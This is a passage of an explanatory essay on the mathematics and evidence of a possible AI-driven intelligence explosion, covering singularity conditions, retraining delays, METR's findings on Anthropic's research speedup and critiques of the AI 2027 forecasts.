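Ord gives a general test for whether growth leads to a singularity. He replaces kA^p in the growth equation with any function f(A) that stays positive:

dA/dt = f(A)

At level A, progress runs at f(A) units per month, so a small gain dA takes dA/f(A) months. Adding up these times from the starting level A₀ gives the time to reach infinity:

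t* = ∫ dA / f(A), from A₀ to infinity

A singularity occurs exactly when this integral is finite. If f(A) = A² and A starts at 1, the integral is 1. If f(A) = A, each doubling of A takes the same amount of time, so the integral is infinite.

The interesting cases are in between. Moravec's equation with a logarithm was one of them, and Ord's example is nearly identical:

dA/dt = A log A

This growth is super-exponential, but squaring A always takes the same amount of time. Going from 10 to 100 takes 0.69 units of time, and so does going from 100 to 10,000 or from 10,000 to 100 million. A would need infinitely many squarings, and therefore infinite time, to become infinite, so there is no singularity. The solution, A = A₀^(e^t), is a double exponential. If A starts at 2, it passes a million at t = 3 and 27 quadrillion at t = 4.

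Ord suggests that A log A might arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each one contributes in proportion to log A, because everyone learns a little from everyone else's work. Their total contribution is then proportional to A log A. Kurzweil had defended the form in the same way. He also found it hard to explain how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge, and he thought double exponential growth was already visible in long-run data.

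Even so, Ord thinks growth is super-exponential but never infinite only for a narrow range of f(A). The usual diminishing returns, or duplicated work among researchers, could easily push f(A) out of that range. The range becomes much wider once the model includes the time each improvement takes.

### Improvements that arrive in steps

An equation for dA/dt treats progress as continuous, with every tiny gain immediately helping to produce the next. In practice a better training method does nothing for AI research until someone has trained a system with it. Ord calls the time for one trip around the feedback loop the generation time. If Aₙ is the level after n trips, the rule becomes

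Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + f(Aₙ)

With f(A) = A² again and a starting level of 1, the stepwise version reaches 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million in its first five generations. The continuous version becomes infinite after one generation, when the stepwise version has only reached 2.

If the generation time is fixed, or can shrink but never below some positive minimum, a singularity is impossible whatever f is. Only a finite number of steps fit before any given date, and each step adds a finite amount.

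Doubling times can be misleading. Suppose each generation in the example lasts three months. The first generation doubles A. The fifth multiplies it by 1,807, which is nearly 11 doublings, so the doubling time has fallen from three months to about eight days. It would keep falling towards zero without a singularity, because new systems still arrive only every three months.

Reaching infinity therefore requires generation times that shrink fast enough that infinitely many of them add up to a finite time. Solomonoff's halving series has this property. The table compares it with series that shrink more slowly, all starting with a one-year generation.

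| Generations completed | Every generation takes 1 year | Generation n takes 1/n years | Each takes half as long as the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 years | 2.9 years | Just under 2 years |
| 100 | 100 years | 5.2 years | Just under 2 years |
| 1 million | 1 million years | 14.4 years | Just under 2 years |

In the third column, the generations become arbitrarily short but their total length still grows without limit, so a singularity is possible only in the last column.

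Ord proves that just one other condition is necessary: A must grow without bound as the generations go by. The gains can shrink from one generation to the next, as long as their sum is infinite. Meeting one condition by a wide margin doesn't make up for failing the other. In his example, a loop in which generation n takes 1/n units of time and multiplies A by 2^A has no singularity, but a loop in which generation n takes 1/n^1.01 units of time and adds only 1/n to A does have one.

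In practice, though, the first loop is far faster. If both start at 1, the first passes 10^600 in its fourth generation. By then the second has gained about 2, and it needs about 100 units of time to reach its singularity. So we can use Ord's theorem to determine precisely whether a model reaches infinity, but it is a poor guide to which of two processes to worry about first.

### When generations can't get any shorter

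Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. Some loops take decades, such as inventing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips. Improving the main phase of training takes months. Redesigning a scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and instructions, can take seconds. But the scaffold is only a small part of what makes an agent a good researcher, and Ord expects the gains from redesigning it to run out quickly if the model itself stays the same.

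Once generations reach their minimum length, growth depends on the gain per generation. If every generation adds a fixed amount to A, growth becomes linear. If every generation raises A by a fixed percentage, which Ord finds quite plausible, growth becomes exponential. In that case, he expects an explosion to begin with the exponential growth that human researchers produce alone. As AI takes over more of the work, generations get shorter and the growth rate climbs, making growth super-exponential. When generations can't get any shorter, growth settles into a new, much faster exponential. Finally, A approaches some ceiling and levels off.

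Suppose each generation raises A by 50%. The first takes a year, and each one after that takes 10% less time than the last, down to a minimum of one month. Without the minimum, A would become infinite after ten years. With it, the super-exponential phase ends after 24 generations, or 9.2 years, when A is nearly 17,000 times its starting level. From then on A doubles every 1.7 months, compared with every 20 months at the start. At the ten-year mark, A is about 650,000 times its starting level.

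The equation with a singularity is a good approximation for most of the ten years in this example. If the minimum time per generation were eight months instead of one, the approximation would fail after four generations. Ord doesn't estimate the minimum for AI research as a whole, so his claim that finite, super-exponential growth is the default relies on his judgement that a minimum exists. The claim doesn't specify how fast progress would be once the minimum was reached.

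### Retraining

The most obvious limit on the speed of a software explosion is the time it takes to train a new system, currently about three months. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which its author, Davidson, presents as a rough research note, estimates how much this training time would slow an explosion.

He guesses that software efficiency has to double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles, which corresponds to a growth exponent of 1.2, though the number could be as low as two or above ten. If developers also have to retrain, they must halve the training time to double the overall pace. They can do that by using one doubling of efficiency to train an equally capable system in half the time, instead of a better system in the same time. The pace then doubles after six doublings of efficiency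 instead of five, so the acceleration takes about 20% longer.

The slowdown is greater if the acceleration would otherwise be very fast. If one doubling of efficiency would have doubled the pace, it now takes two. With the exponent from Chan and colleagues, the pace doubles after 2.6 doublings of efficiency. Requiring one more would delay the singularity in their model from 16.7 months to about 23.

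Davidson also built a simple simulation in which AI suddenly takes over all the research while training runs are still long. Software efficiency is doubling roughly once a month when the simulation starts. In the version with retraining, half of the computing power goes to research and half to continuously retraining the AI. The table gives the time until software efficiency becomes infinite.

| Doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First training run took 30 days | First training run took 100 days |
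|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

These delays are much longer than 20%, mainly because the first calculation assumes that developers shorten training runs gradually as progress speeds up. By the time software is improving ten times as fast as today, training in that calculation takes far less than 100 days. Part of the delay also comes from giving research only half of the computing power, which would roughly double the times by itself and accounts for most of the delay in the 30-day column.

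Forethought concludes that an explosion is unlikely to finish in less than ten months unless training runs have already become much shorter or AI improves a lot without retraining. Better prompts, better tools and more efficient ways to run a model need no retraining and take effect almost at once.

Both calculations assume that training time can shrink towards zero, which Ord doubts. They also assume that developers can always finish a training run sooner by spreading it over more chips or reducing the computation it needs. Forethought accepts that retraining could slow an explosion much more if some training steps have to happen one after another.

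### Years of progress in one year

Nobody expects progress to become infinite, so a more useful measure of speed is how many years of ordinary progress an explosion would fit into one year. Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated this in 2025 with the simulation for Forethought that assumes a limit on software efficiency. They randomly drew the distance to that limit, the initial speedup in software progress from full automation (2 to 32 times as fast), and the starting value of the returns ratio r (0.4 to 3.6).

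"How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?" gives a probability of about 60% that more than three years of AI progress would happen in less than one year, and about 20% that more than ten years would. A year of progress here means what better software and more computing power together have recently achieved in a year, so better software alone would have to achieve as much as both.

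Much of the 60% may come from the initial speedup. Suppose automation makes software progress eight times as fast, and it then stays at that pace. If software has accounted for about half of recent progress, the first year would still bring about four years' worth of progress at the recent rate.

The range for the limit, 6 to 16 factors of ten, came largely from interviews in which people guessed how far efficiency could improve beyond the human brain's. In a later discussion, one author agreed that the true uncertainty is far greater than the simulation allowed, and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely.

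Ord describes a constant tenfold speedup, which involves no acceleration and is not an explosion by the mathematical definition. Each year would still bring a decade of progress at the old rate, and a company three months behind its rival would be behind by what used to be two and a half years of progress.

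## Do the data so far show self-sustaining acceleration?

When a company's AI starts improving twice as fast, the cause may be more researchers, more chips, more help from the company's own AI, or some combination of these. The acceleration is self-sustaining only if progress would keep speeding up with the number of people and the amount of computing power held fixed. Nobody has observed this, because the leading AI companies keep hiring people and buying chips. Researchers can only test for it indirectly, by estimating how strong each link in the feedback loop is, or by measuring how much progress has sped up and trying to work out how much of the speedup AI caused.

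### Fifteen per cent and nine per cent

Cunningham and colleagues take the first approach. In their model, A is algorithmic efficiency, and a rise in A affects the speed of further progress through two paths. The direct path is the one in Jones's equation. In the other, more efficient algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps researchers find better algorithms. The strength of a path is the product of the elasticities along it. Acceleration is self-sustaining if the strengths of the paths add up to more than 1, which is a more detailed form of the condition p > 1.

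To bring in data, they rearrange the condition into a product of three numbers:

r × a × b > 1

Here r is the returns ratio, a is the proportion by which research effort rises when AI gains one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and b is the number of points AI gains when algorithmic efficiency rises by a factor of e (about 2.7).

Cunningham and colleagues have the best data for b. Epoch's scores rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, with a slope of about 6.5. They assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency helps as much as doubling compute, so they use the same slope for both. They set r to 1 because algorithmic efficiency, research staff and chips have all been growing about threefold a year. They have almost no evidence for a, so they calculate how large it would need to be for the loop to sustain itself. With r at 1 and b at 6.5, a has to be above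 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so the loop would be self-sustaining if switching to the newer model raised the productivity of Anthropic's research by more than about 15%.

To estimate the real figure roughly, they compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. Studies at that time hadn't established that AI made engineers any faster. More recently, Anthropic's engineers said in a company survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, since 1.09 to the 16th power is about 4. With that figure, the product of the three numbers is just under 0.6.

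The 15% threshold assumes that r is 1, and a higher r would lower it. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates of algorithmic progress ranging from 3 to 10 times a year. If efficiency rises tenfold a year while research effort triples, r is 2.1 and the threshold drops to 7%, which is below the 9%. But research effort may be growing faster too. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If effort also rises tenfold a year, r is 1 and the threshold is still 15%.

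The 9% could be too high or too low. It is an average over 16 points, and the latest points have probably added more than the first ones. If productivity doubled over the first ten points and doubled again over the last six, the current value of a would be 12%. But Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. They also note that AI raises research output by less than it raises people's productivity, because labour is only one of the inputs. If labour has a weight of one-third and σ is 1, making it four times as productive raises research effort only 1.6-fold. That is about 3% per point, a fifth of what the loop needs.

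### How productive does AI make people?

The fourfold gain, which the engineers self-reported, is the only number in the calculation that comes from inside a company. METR has collected several other measurements of this kind, and most are lower.

In METR's trial in early 2025, programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they used AI. When METR (2026) repeated the trial, it estimated that some of the same programmers were 18% faster with AI, though the confidence interval ran from 38% faster to 9% slower. It estimated a 4% gain for new recruits. METR thinks the true gain could be much higher, because the repeat trial missed some of the people and tasks that AI may help most.

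In a survey of technical workers, METR (2026) asked how much faster AI made them and how much more valuable it made their work. The median answers were 3 times for speed and 1.4 to 2 times for value. Someone can work much faster by doing more easy tasks, so value is the better guide to research progress.

Anthropic also reports that its engineers now add about eight times as much code a day as in 2024. METR (2026) calculated the resulting gain, assuming that the new code is as good as the old and that engineers had spent half their time coding. In the simplest model, the gain is a factor of the square root of 8, or about 2.8. If AI speeds up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code, the gain is between 2.3 and 2.7. Wordier code would reduce it further, while any help with other tasks would increase it. A gain of 2.8 over the same 16 points is about 7% per point.

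None of these figures reaches 15%. But they measure the effect of having AI at all, while the condition is about the effect of making AI slightly better. A company could get a modest total benefit from AI even if the latest model helps much more than the one before.

### Naam's larger gap

The technologist Ramez Naam argued in September 2026 that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. The calculation above gives a similar gap if labour has a weight of one-third. The loop is then about 5 times too weak if AI makes researchers four times as productive, and about 11 times too weak if it makes them twice as productive. Much of the disagreement between a gap of less than 2 and a gap of 5 to 10 could therefore come from whether one counts a gain in people's productivity as an equal gain in research.

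Naam's case also relies on what AI can do without help. OpenAI published how often its models complete real research tasks, grouped by how long each task would take a person. On tasks of less than 15 minutes, the models succeeded without human intervention 86% of the time. The task length at which they succeeded 80% of the time was roughly 15 minutes, and it was no greater in July than the average for the first seven months of the year. On METR's standard programming tasks, the same measure was three hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

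The success rate could have stayed flat while the models improved if people gave better models harder problems during those months. Li and colleagues note that OpenAI also reported its researchers delegating more complex tasks. Naam himself warns that OpenAI's tasks and METR's are not directly comparable.

Anthropic's measures similarly show a large contribution from AI but little independence. According to Naam, AI now collaborates on or leads more than 90% of the company's research tasks but completes none of them autonomously. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison in which Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people did 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025. However, Anthropic also found that large gaps remain in Claude's judgement when choosing goals.

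This is good evidence against full automation of AI research today, but weaker evidence against acceleration, which doesn't require full automation. METR (2026) similarly argued that Anthropic's February risk report had overlooked the possibility that research could speed up substantially before AI could do all of it.

### The rising price of progress

According to Noahpinion, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of progress has required more research spending than the last. They also estimate an economic model of recursive self-improvement and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an intelligence explosion less likely.

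How much less likely depends on how fast they are getting harder to find, as the example of computer chips showed. The increase in resources needed for each unit of progress also depends on the unit. On an index like Epoch's, a system whose algorithms stay the same needs about 17% more training compute for each extra point, so a ten-point gain takes nearly five times as much. Each point would take more compute than the last even if algorithms never became harder to improve.

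### METR's report on Anthropic

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR took the second approach, examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff to measure the speedup and look for its cause. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's main finding that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The scores come from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Overall, METR estimates that progress on well-defined tasks is about twice as fast as it was between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR thinks the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3.

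METR is confident that the speedup was not due to faster growth in Anthropic's training compute. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR thinks a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the speedup but couldn't explain why it has lasted. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the speedup, mostly by assisting researchers, but calls this number very uncertain.

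Outsiders can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic, which had the right to redact confidential information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, from ETV Bharat (2026), quotes the company's reason. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, wrote that explaining what drives the speedup would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check and said Anthropic would publish its own analysis.

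The 1.9 estimate has problems too. AECI covers tasks that are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate how much AI has improved overall. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make almost any later period look fast. And the result depends partly on models that Anthropic hasn't released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that someone looking only at the public models could argue that there was one jump, when Mythos arrived, and no lasting change in pace. He thinks this argument fails once the unreleased models are included. The earlier public estimate of the speedup was 1.7.

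Anthropic employees using the company's best internal model gave a far higher figure in informal polls. They said it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a roughly tenfold gain over 16 points would reach the threshold. If the internal model is better than Opus 4.8, it is more than 16 points above 3.7 Sonnet, so the gain per point would be somewhat lower, but it could still be close to 15%. METR considers the polls very weak evidence, because people answered them with little effort and a faster employee doesn't speed up the whole company to the same degree. Anthropic's measured progress had only doubled.

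### Why a doubling doesn't settle the question

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it may seem to follow that the loop sustains itself. It doesn't, and we can use Cunningham and colleagues' model to see why. Call the product r × a × b the strength of the loop. Suppose growth in staff and computing power would add 10 points a year to the index without any help from AI, and suppose the strength is 0.5. The 10 points make research productive enough to add another 5, which add another 2.5, and so on. The total approaches 20 points a year. More generally, if the strength s stays constant and below 1, and the outside inputs keep growing as before, progress eventually settles at

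1 / (1 − s)

times the pace it would have had without the loop. At a strength of 0.5 that is a permanent doubling. But if staff and computing power stop growing, progress starts to slow down.

We can therefore put the estimates on one scale. For METR's figures, the table assumes that AI caused 80% of the increase in pace and that progress has already settled. For Naam's estimate, it assumes that he measures the strength of the loop in the same way.

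| Estimate | Strength of the loop | Eventual pace compared with no loop |
|---|---|---|
| Naam: 5 to 10 times too weak | 0.1 to 0.2 | 1.1 to 1.25 times |
| METR's report: progress 1.3 to 3 times as fast | 0.2 to 0.5 | 1.2 to 2.1 times |
| Cunningham and colleagues: 9% per point | Just under 0.6 | About 2.4 times |
| Self-sustaining | Above 1 | Keeps rising |

On this reading, METR's result is compatible with a loop well below the threshold, and the estimates are closer together than they first appear. The low end of METR's range for the loop's strength meets the high end of Naam's.

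The assumption that progress has settled may be wrong. When a loop gets stronger, the pace rises gradually towards its new level, so an early measurement understates the loop's strength. If that strength were above 1, the pace would also have to double before rising further. METR found no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in that conclusion and changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the investigation.

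The speedup could also be temporary. Cunningham and colleagues describe a growth spurt in which AI improves only some of a laboratory's algorithms. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI improves only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient makes training as a whole 1.8 times as efficient. Making it 100 times as efficient raises the overall gain only to 1.98, and no further improvement to that process can take it past 2. Progress might look self-sustaining for a while, but it would then stall unless AI learned to improve the other process too.

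Anthropic has set a threshold for when AI speeds up research enough to produce two years of progress in one. In August, it said that its models had not reached this threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by Mowshowitz, thinks from reading the new report that they now have. The threshold measures speed, so Anthropic could cross it with a feedback loop that would fade if the supply of new chips stopped growing.

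### The public trend

Public data can't show who or what did the research, but they should show whether AI as a whole is improving faster. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fitted several curves, including a straight line and one that heads for a singularity, to part of the record and checked how well each predicted the rest. It found strong evidence of acceleration on three of its four measures of capability.

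Epoch attributes the acceleration it found to reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering. Such an invention can speed up progress whether or not AI helped to make it, so the acceleration doesn't imply a feedback loop. Even a curve that predicts progress well doesn't identify its cause.

Later readings differ. In his September article, Naam saw no sign yet of progress speeding up, and Noahpinion, writing after METR's report, describes the Epoch index as rising at a steady, rapid rate. This could be true even if METR is right about Anthropic, because the index leaves out unreleased models and a single company can accelerate without changing the industry trend much, especially if it started from behind.

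Because the index follows the logarithm of training compute, a steady rise in points per year means that the product of efficiency and computing power is growing exponentially. If the number of points gained per year doubles, the exponential growth rate of that product has also doubled, so acceleration of the index is a demanding test.

### What a finite record can't show

Better data could settle how strong the loop is now, but not whether growth leads to a singularity, even if researchers measured every past level of A without error. Ord shows that a singularity depends on a global property of the growth function f(A). Faster growth at some levels can make up for slow growth at others, so the answer depends on levels that nobody has reached.

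Two imaginary cases, both starting at A = 1, show how extending an observed curve can give the wrong forecast. In the first, f(A) is A² until A reaches 1,000, and 1,000A from then on. Growth fits the p = 2 curve exactly over a thousandfold improvement, but then becomes exponential, so there is no singularity. In the second, f(A) is A until A reaches 1,000, and A²/1,000 after that. Growth is exactly exponential for 6.9 units of time, and A becomes infinite one unit later.

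Measurements over a finite range therefore cannot confirm or exclude a singularity without an assumption about the form of f. Ord makes a related point about growth at a rate like A log A, which is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite in finite time. Such growth looks vanishingly unlikely if one assumes that f is a power of A, but that conclusion comes mostly from the assumption.

Cunningham and colleagues' condition is easier to test because it concerns only the present level of A.

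### How many improvements would an observer need?

Li and colleagues ask how quickly one could recognise acceleration if the form of the equation were known. They start from the equation that Chan and colleagues use, but replace smooth progress with separate improvements that arrive at random times and each multiply A by some factor. As A rises, the average wait for the next improvement gets shorter. They prove that in this model an explosion is certain if r is above 1 and impossible otherwise, so chance affects only the date of an explosion.

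They then imagine an observer who has to decide whether improvements are arriving at a steady rate or an accelerating one. The observer waits for a fixed number of improvements, n, and then decides once. To keep the chance of either mistake at 5% or less, the observer needs approximately

n = 3.19 / ℓ^(2/3)

where ℓ is how much the logarithm of the arrival rate rises with each improvement. If ℓ is eight times smaller, the observer needs only four times as many improvements, because the difference between the two hypotheses keeps growing as the record gets longer.

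The table applies this formula to the values from Chan and colleagues, where p is 1.39 and software efficiency initially doubles every 4.5 months. The formula is accurate only for small improvements, so the last row uses the exact number.

| Each improvement raises efficiency by | Improvements needed | Expected months until the decision | Expected months left until the singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
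| 1% | About 130 | 7 | 10 |
| 5% | About 45 | 10 | 7 |
| 100% | 9 | 17 | Less than 2 |

The observer can recognise the acceleration with more than half of the time left if progress comes from many small improvements. If progress comes from a few large ones, the observer can recognise it only near the end, after efficiency has risen about 500-fold.

Li and colleagues made the test as easy as they could by assuming that the observer knows the initial rate, knows how strong any acceleration would be, and sees every improvement the moment it happens. Li and colleagues expect the number of improvements needed to rise by about 60% if the observer doesn't know the initial rate, though they haven't proved it. If the acceleration could be arbitrarily weak, no fixed number of improvements is enough. Real observers have much less information, since the public sees finished models instead of the improvements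 inside them. Even METR, which had unusual access, based its estimate of the speedup largely on the scores of one company's models.

### Forecasting the date

In Li and colleagues' model, the error in predicting the date of a singularity shrinks in absolute terms as the date approaches, but not as a fraction of the time remaining. If each improvement doubles efficiency and the forecaster knows all the parameters, the expected time left is always 4.2 times the current doubling time, and 90% of outcomes lie between 2.1 and 7.1 times the doubling time.

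| Current doubling time | Expected time left | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 months | 19 months | 10 to 32 months |
| 1 month | 4.2 months | 2.1 to 7.1 months |
| 1 week | 4.2 weeks | 2.1 to 7.1 weeks |

The upper end of the range is more than three times the lower end in every row. A government that needs 12 months to prepare and wants a 95% chance of finishing in time has to start while the doubling time is still at least 5.6 months, which is longer than the 4.5 months at which Chan and colleagues' calculation begins. Smaller improvements make the date much more predictable, because the random delays average out. The typical error is about 4% of the time left if each improvement adds 1%, compared with 37% if each one is a doubling.

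All of this assumes that the forecaster knows r, but nobody does. Li and colleagues use an example distribution for r that matches one published 90% interval, 0.727 to 2.094, and gives a 74% chance that r is above 1. If r is above 1 and progress is smooth, the median wait for the singularity is 17 months, with a 15% chance that it takes more than five years and a 7% chance that it takes more than ten. The average wait is infinite, even though the singularity is certain to come under these assumptions, because the wait grows without limit as r gets closer to 1.

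## Do the models tell us more than their authors' assumptions?

Li and colleagues got their 74% chance that r is above 1 by choosing a distribution that matches one published interval. Every estimated probability of an intelligence explosion depends on a choice like that. When there is little data, the modeller has to guess, and critics can reasonably complain that the output only restates that guess with unjustified precision.

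As an invented example, suppose a modeller thinks r is log-normal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve, with a log standard deviation of 0.6. This implies a 90% chance that r is within a factor of 2.7 of its median.

| Modeller's median for r | 90% range | Chance that r is above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.30 to 2.1 | Just over 35% |
| 1.0 | 0.37 to 2.7 | 50% |
| 1.2 | 0.45 to 3.2 | About 62% |

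The rows differ only in the median, which determines whether an explosion is more likely than not. The evidence doesn't rule out any of the three medians. In the earlier image recognition example, r was 0.82 or 1.45, depending on whose measurement of algorithmic progress one used. A simulation with 200,000 random draws would put the bottom row at 61.9%, plus or minus about 0.1 percentage points. That margin depends on the number of draws and doesn't reflect how much anyone knows about AI.

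The complaint is fair when the result is a single probability like this. A larger model might do better, because working out what several guesses imply together can show that they conflict with each other or with what has already happened. One test is whether building a model has ever changed a modeller's mind, and why. The best-documented case is AI 2027.

### The curve behind AI 2027

AI 2027 is a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. A small forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, published it in April 2025, and almost a million people visited the website within weeks. In the podcast interview AXRP's *50* (2026), co-author Eli Lifland explained that the group knew of no good scenario that tried to follow events all the way through. None of the authors thought 2027 was the median year. They published forecasts alongside the story to show that it was plausible.

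The timelines forecast estimated when a leading company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task its best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply. A separate takeoff forecast covered what would happen next. The simpler of the two timelines methods started from METR's time horizon, here the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time. This horizon was 15 minutes, with a doubling time of 4.5 months. Each forecaster then chose the horizon at which an AI would count as a superhuman coder. Lifland chose ten years and Nikola Jurkovic chose 1.5 months.

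In a little under half of the simulations, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), a computational physicist who writes as titotal worked out what this implies. The doubling times are 4.5 months, 4.05 months, 3.65 months and so on, and infinitely many of them add up to

4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

The horizon therefore becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting value. The table gives the time to reach each forecaster's threshold, counting a working year as 2,000 hours. The table leaves out the model's further speedup from AI's help with research.

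| Starting horizon | Threshold | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.5 months | 3.7 years | 2.4 years |
| 15 minutes | 10 years | 6.1 years | 3.1 years |
| 15 nanoseconds | 1.5 months | 17 years | 3.7 years |
| 15 nanoseconds | 10 years | 20 years | 3.7 years |

In the last column, shortening the starting horizon by a factor of 60 billion delays the superhuman coder by little more than a year. A Reddit user had already set the starting horizon to 15 nanoseconds in the AI 2027 code, and the most likely arrival date was still the middle of 2026, although the median was 2035.

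Lifland and colleagues (2025) reply in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* that anyone who changes the starting horizon should also change the initial doubling time, since a much weaker AI should start with a much longer one if doublings get easier as AI becomes more capable. That is a good answer to the nanosecond example, but it provides no evidence for the 10% figure. The horizon would become infinite after 90 months with 5%, and after 30 months with 15%. The original model included no uncertainty about the 10%, while the caption of a graph on the AI 2027 website gave 15%. Lifland accepts that the choice of function was fairly arbitrary and that the graph did not represent the model well.

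Lifland gives conceptual reasons for using some curve of this kind. An AI that beats people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon. If AI gets that good at some finite level of computing power and efficiency, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. He also thinks planning and correcting mistakes, which matter most in long tasks, carry over between tasks better than specialised knowledge does.

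titotal objects that, with the model's own values, the horizon would go from 1,000 to 10,000 working years in about five weeks, too little time for computing power or data to change much. Both sides could be right about different things. The horizon might shoot up because errors on METR's kind of task were approaching zero, as in Ord's example of accuracy and time between failures, without an equally sudden rise in ability.

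The data couldn't settle the matter, because METR's graph had only 11 points and titotal fitted two super-exponential curves to them about equally well. The time horizon in 2030 was infinite on one curve and a few months on the other. Titotal also drew six curves, with plausible excuses for ignoring some of the points, on which superhuman coders arrived anywhere from within a year to never. Lifland and colleagues liked this part of the critique and agreed that many different lines fit. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* argues that much of the dispute concerns how closely a model should match past data, and that titotal's standard is sometimes too strict. But if several curves fit the data equally well, a stricter standard wouldn't have narrowed them to one.

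### A bug worth nine months

The model assumed that AI already made research 1.1 times as fast as it would be without AI, and that a superhuman coder would make it 8.5 times as fast (Lifland's median). When titotal ran the calculation backwards to 2022 with Jurkovic's values, the factor fell to about 0.6. Taken literally, this meant that AI had been slowing researchers down, which contradicted Jurkovic's own estimate of a 3–30% speedup for that period.

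The cause was a coding mistake. Halfway to the superhuman coder, the program took the geometric mean of 1.1 and 8.5, which is 3.06. Lifland had meant to take the geometric mean of only the gains, 0.1 and 7.5, and then add 1, which gives 1.87. According to Lifland and colleagues, fixing this alone made his median nine months later. All the corrections prompted by titotal's critique and another by Peter Johnson, and a few the group found itself, moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

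Writing a model down lets outsiders find mistakes like this, which they couldn't find in somebody's intuition. The group hadn't run the model backwards before publishing, so it took a hostile reader to find this one.

The original complaint applies better to the group's preferred second method. It began with the date when AI would match the best human score on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. The write-up showed a curve fitted to past scores, but the simulation used dates that the forecasters had entered themselves. Jurkovic's most likely date fell well before the range given by the fitted curve. When a commenter suggested that the technical details were free parameters tuned to match the authors' intuitions, Lifland replied that he had tried not to do that but "probably implicitly did to some extent".

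titotal thinks people shouldn't base life decisions on this flawed model and should prefer plans that work under extreme uncertainty. Lifland replies that people can't avoid such decisions, because someone who goes to law school is already betting that AI won't make the degree worthless too soon, whether or not they make an explicit forecast. *The practical value of flawed models* adds that extreme uncertainty should itself imply a real chance of human-level AI within our lifetimes, and that most people do nothing to prepare for it. These are good reasons to take an early date seriously, but they would be equally good without the model, so they don't show that it made the forecast more accurate.

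### The replacement model

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced both of its forecasts with a single model, the *AI Futures Model*, which has three stages. In the first, AI learns to do all of a company's coding. The model still extrapolates METR's horizon, but allows for slower growth in computing power and for AI's help with research. In the second stage, AI comes to match the best human researcher in "research taste", the skill of choosing research directions and learning from experiments. The third stage runs from there to superintelligence.

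By the third stage, better coding adds little because the company has limited computing power for experiments. Progress can still accelerate through research taste alone if AI's taste improves fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Depending on the parameter values, the simulations range from a takeoff of a few months to one that stalls until more computing power is available. AI Futures Project says only some of those values come from data and calls the rest "intuitive guesses".

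The new model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one. The group attributes more of the change in its views to better modelling than to new evidence, mainly because it now expects less help from AI before coding is fully automated. This supports the critics in one way, since the original date can't have depended much on facts if the forecast could move by several years with few new ones.

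On the other hand, the model produced results that its authors had not assumed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, found that they clashed with his sense of where AI was heading. He decided that his intuition was probably wrong and moved his forecast later, although he still gives the intuition some weight. Lifland, by contrast, had distrusted an earlier version, which gave a median of December 2028, and had guessed 2030 instead. He now thinks his guess was better than the model's answer. For the same reason, he moved the new model's median from late 2030 to mid-2032 in his own forecast, with a 10% chance that the date comes after 2085.

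AI 2027's trend extrapolation has done well so far. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had the 15-minute horizon from which the model started. By METR's measure, Claude Mythos Preview reached about three hours a little over a year later. That is 3.6 doublings, which should have taken 16 months at a constant pace, or 14 months if each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. (METR has revised its tasks since then, so the comparison is rough.) The two predictions differ by only two months, so the result doesn't show which is right. The story's date for the superhuman coder, March 2027, is still in the future.

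### Asking researchers instead

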